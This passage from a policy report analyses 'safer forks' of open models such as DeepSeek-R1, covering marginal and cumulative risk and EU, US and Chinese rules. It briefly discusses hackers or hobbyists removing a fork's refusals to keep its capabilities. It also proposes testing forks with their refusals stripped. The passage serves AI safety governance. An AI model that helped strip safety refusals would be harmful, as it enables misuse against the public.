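The most serious way a safer fork can add risk is by being more capable than the original. Wallace and colleagues warn that training for harmless skills, such as general science, can also produce dangerous ones, and K3.1 Pro is a clear example. The published forks of R1 hardly changed in ability, so the risk they add this way is probably negligible. But if a fork combined safety training with better coding to attract users, hackers could remove its refusals and keep the better coding. A fork's makers could check for added capability by removing the refusals from both the fork and the original and running both through the same hacking and biology tests. If the fork did better, they should treat it as a new model.

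A fork could also add risk by being easier to run than the original. If the original were too large for most people to run, and the fork's publisher compressed it to fit on a laptop or offered it free through an inference provider, more people could misuse it. For a popular model like R1, a fork added little of this risk because others had already compressed the model and hosted it widely. MAI-DS-R1 was harder to run than R1 because its files were twice as large. The risk is larger for an obscure original that nobody has compressed.

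The word "safe" in a fork's name could lead deployers to drop other protections. The earlier comparison of forks and filters used illustrative rates of 6 harms per 10,000 sessions for the original with a filter, 2.4 for the fork with a filter and 8 for the fork alone. A deployer who replaces a filtered original with an unfiltered fork therefore goes from 6 to 8. If a fraction *q* of the deployers who switch also drop their filter, the average rate for the group is

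> **2.4 × (1 − *q*) + 8 × *q***

This exceeds 6 when *q* is above about 64%. If only a tenth of filter users dropped their filter, the rate would be just under 3, about half the previous rate. On these numbers, the label would have to mislead most filter users before the fork did net harm among them. The threshold would be lower for a fork with less effective safety training.

Kapoor and colleagues note that nobody has settled how developers and users of open models should divide responsibility for safety. They recommend that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to deployers. For a safer fork, one sentence on the model's page telling deployers to keep their filters would address much of the problem. A list of the harms the training did not cover would also help.

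Finally, a fork might reduce the pressure on the original developer to make its model safer. DeepSeek could decide to leave safety training to others, or a company could release a riskier model because it expects somebody to fix it. This would be harmful, since far more people use the original than any fork. Forks could also increase the pressure, because if a third party can greatly improve a model's refusals with 1,000 examples, it is harder for the developer to claim that safety training is too expensive. The known forks have had so few downloads that they have probably not relieved DeepSeek of much pressure. DeepSeek commissioned an outside safety assessment and published its release policy after several forks of R1 had appeared, but this doesn't show that the forks had any influence.

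### Small increases that add up

Critics of marginal risk object that a series of releases can greatly increase the total risk even if each one adds little. If every new model is 10% more dangerous than the strongest one before it, the tenth is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point, yet no single release looks alarming. Two companies could also alternate releases, each citing the other's latest model as proof that its own adds no risk. Tse and colleagues accept the objection and ask developers to review regularly whether the accumulated increase calls for a stricter threshold.

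Defenders of marginal-risk frameworks can argue that withholding a model doesn't remove the equally dangerous ones already online. That is true of each decision alone, but if every developer reasons this way, each release becomes a justification for the next.

A better reply is to combine marginal risk with a fixed limit, which is what red lines are meant to provide. In DeepSeek's policy, an L1 model can't raise the maximum, because it has to be below the strongest open-weight model. An L2 model can, but only up to the level of leading closed models, which keeps rising. Only the red lines stay fixed, and without numerical limits a company under commercial pressure may interpret them loosely. Zhidongxi reports that DeepSeek will record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which is useful but doesn't cap the cumulative risk.

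Developers could also compare every release with the models available on a fixed date. Zhang notes that marginal-risk comparisons can mislead unless they share a baseline, which is often difficult to establish. A fixed date would make comparisons between companies easier, but it would become less relevant each year as defences change. For example, an ability that was dangerous in 2024 may matter less once software makers have fixed the flaws it could exploit. Kapoor and colleagues include such changes in their fifth step.

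The objection is weak against a fork that only adds refusals, because even a hundred such forks would add no ability more dangerous than those already available. It does apply to forks that add abilities. If one team improves a model's coding and a second team builds on that fork, the second team should compare its version with both the original model and the first team's fork.

### When European law makes a modifier a provider

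The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting how it works, with partial exemptions for open models. According to Tse and colleagues, a fork's maker becomes a provider once its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most advanced models). Read literally, this rule could apply to the maker of a much safer fork, since a large reduction in risk is also a significant change.

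The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer a more practical test. As a rule of thumb, a modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Safer forks use far less. Kapoor and colleagues cite 3.3 million processor-hours for training Meta's Llama 2 models, which would put the threshold at 1.1 million. Training an eight-billion-weight model on STAR-1's examples took six processor-hours. The models and processors differ, but not by enough to account for such a large gap. Training on Microsoft's much larger dataset for MAI-DS-R1 would also fall far below the threshold.

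The rule keeps the legal burden of publishing a safer fork low. Even a modifier that exceeded the computing-power threshold would have duties only for its own changes. But the Act's provider duties give nobody a reason to check whether a small fork is as safe as its name suggests. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals with equally little computing power also stays below the threshold.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a provision for "similarly safe or safer" models. Under the code's July 2025 text, a signatory does not need outside evaluators if its new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model." The signatory must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The research nonprofit METR (2025) made a template for company safety policies, based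 mainly on the code, in which comparing the new model with a reference model is a separate step of the risk assessment.

This differs from marginal risk, where the baseline only has to be available. A fork that is safer than a dangerous original would have negative marginal risk, but the original could not serve as a safe reference model. A third party may also know too little about how the developer trained the original model. The provision therefore mainly helps companies that update their own models. Most safer forks fall outside the code anyway, because their makers are not providers of models with systemic risk.

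The Commission can revise both texts, so a publisher whose fork is close to either line should check the current wording.

European law could influence forks more through the people who deploy them. ChinaTechNews points out that, under the AI Act, organisations may have to test DeepSeek's weights themselves before using them in high-risk applications. A hospital might then prefer a fork whose publisher has released detailed test results that cover the hospital's own use, because it would have less testing left to do.

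### American and Chinese rules

Zhang observes that governments acting on the gravest kinds of misuse have mostly enforced transparency and have seldom prescribed technical safeguards. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage risks. As passed in September 2025, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any that a developer adds by modifying an earlier model. Training DeepSeek-R1 took only a few percent of that, so the law does not cover R1 or its safer forks. If the original model is above the threshold, it is less clear whether a fork's maker would have to count the original developer's training as its own.

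The federal government had no binding rules for open-weight models in mid-2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*. President Biden's 2023 order had set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Voluntary guidelines from NIST remained.

Any new American rule based on computing power has to address whether a fork inherits the original model's total. If it does, a university group that spends an hour on safety training could acquire the same duties as a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars. If it doesn't, someone can strip out a large model's refusals and republish it without any duties. Lawmakers could avoid both results by looking at how a modification changes the model's abilities and refusals, and exempting modifications that only make it safer. Regulators would then need a test for "safer," and the forks from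 Microsoft and Huawei show how much publishers disagree about what that word means.

China may restrict some original models before anyone can fork them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging system in which developers could freely release models with basic abilities, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 the government also proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware. Such rules could prevent far more deliberate misuse than a safer fork can, because they would apply before the weights are public.
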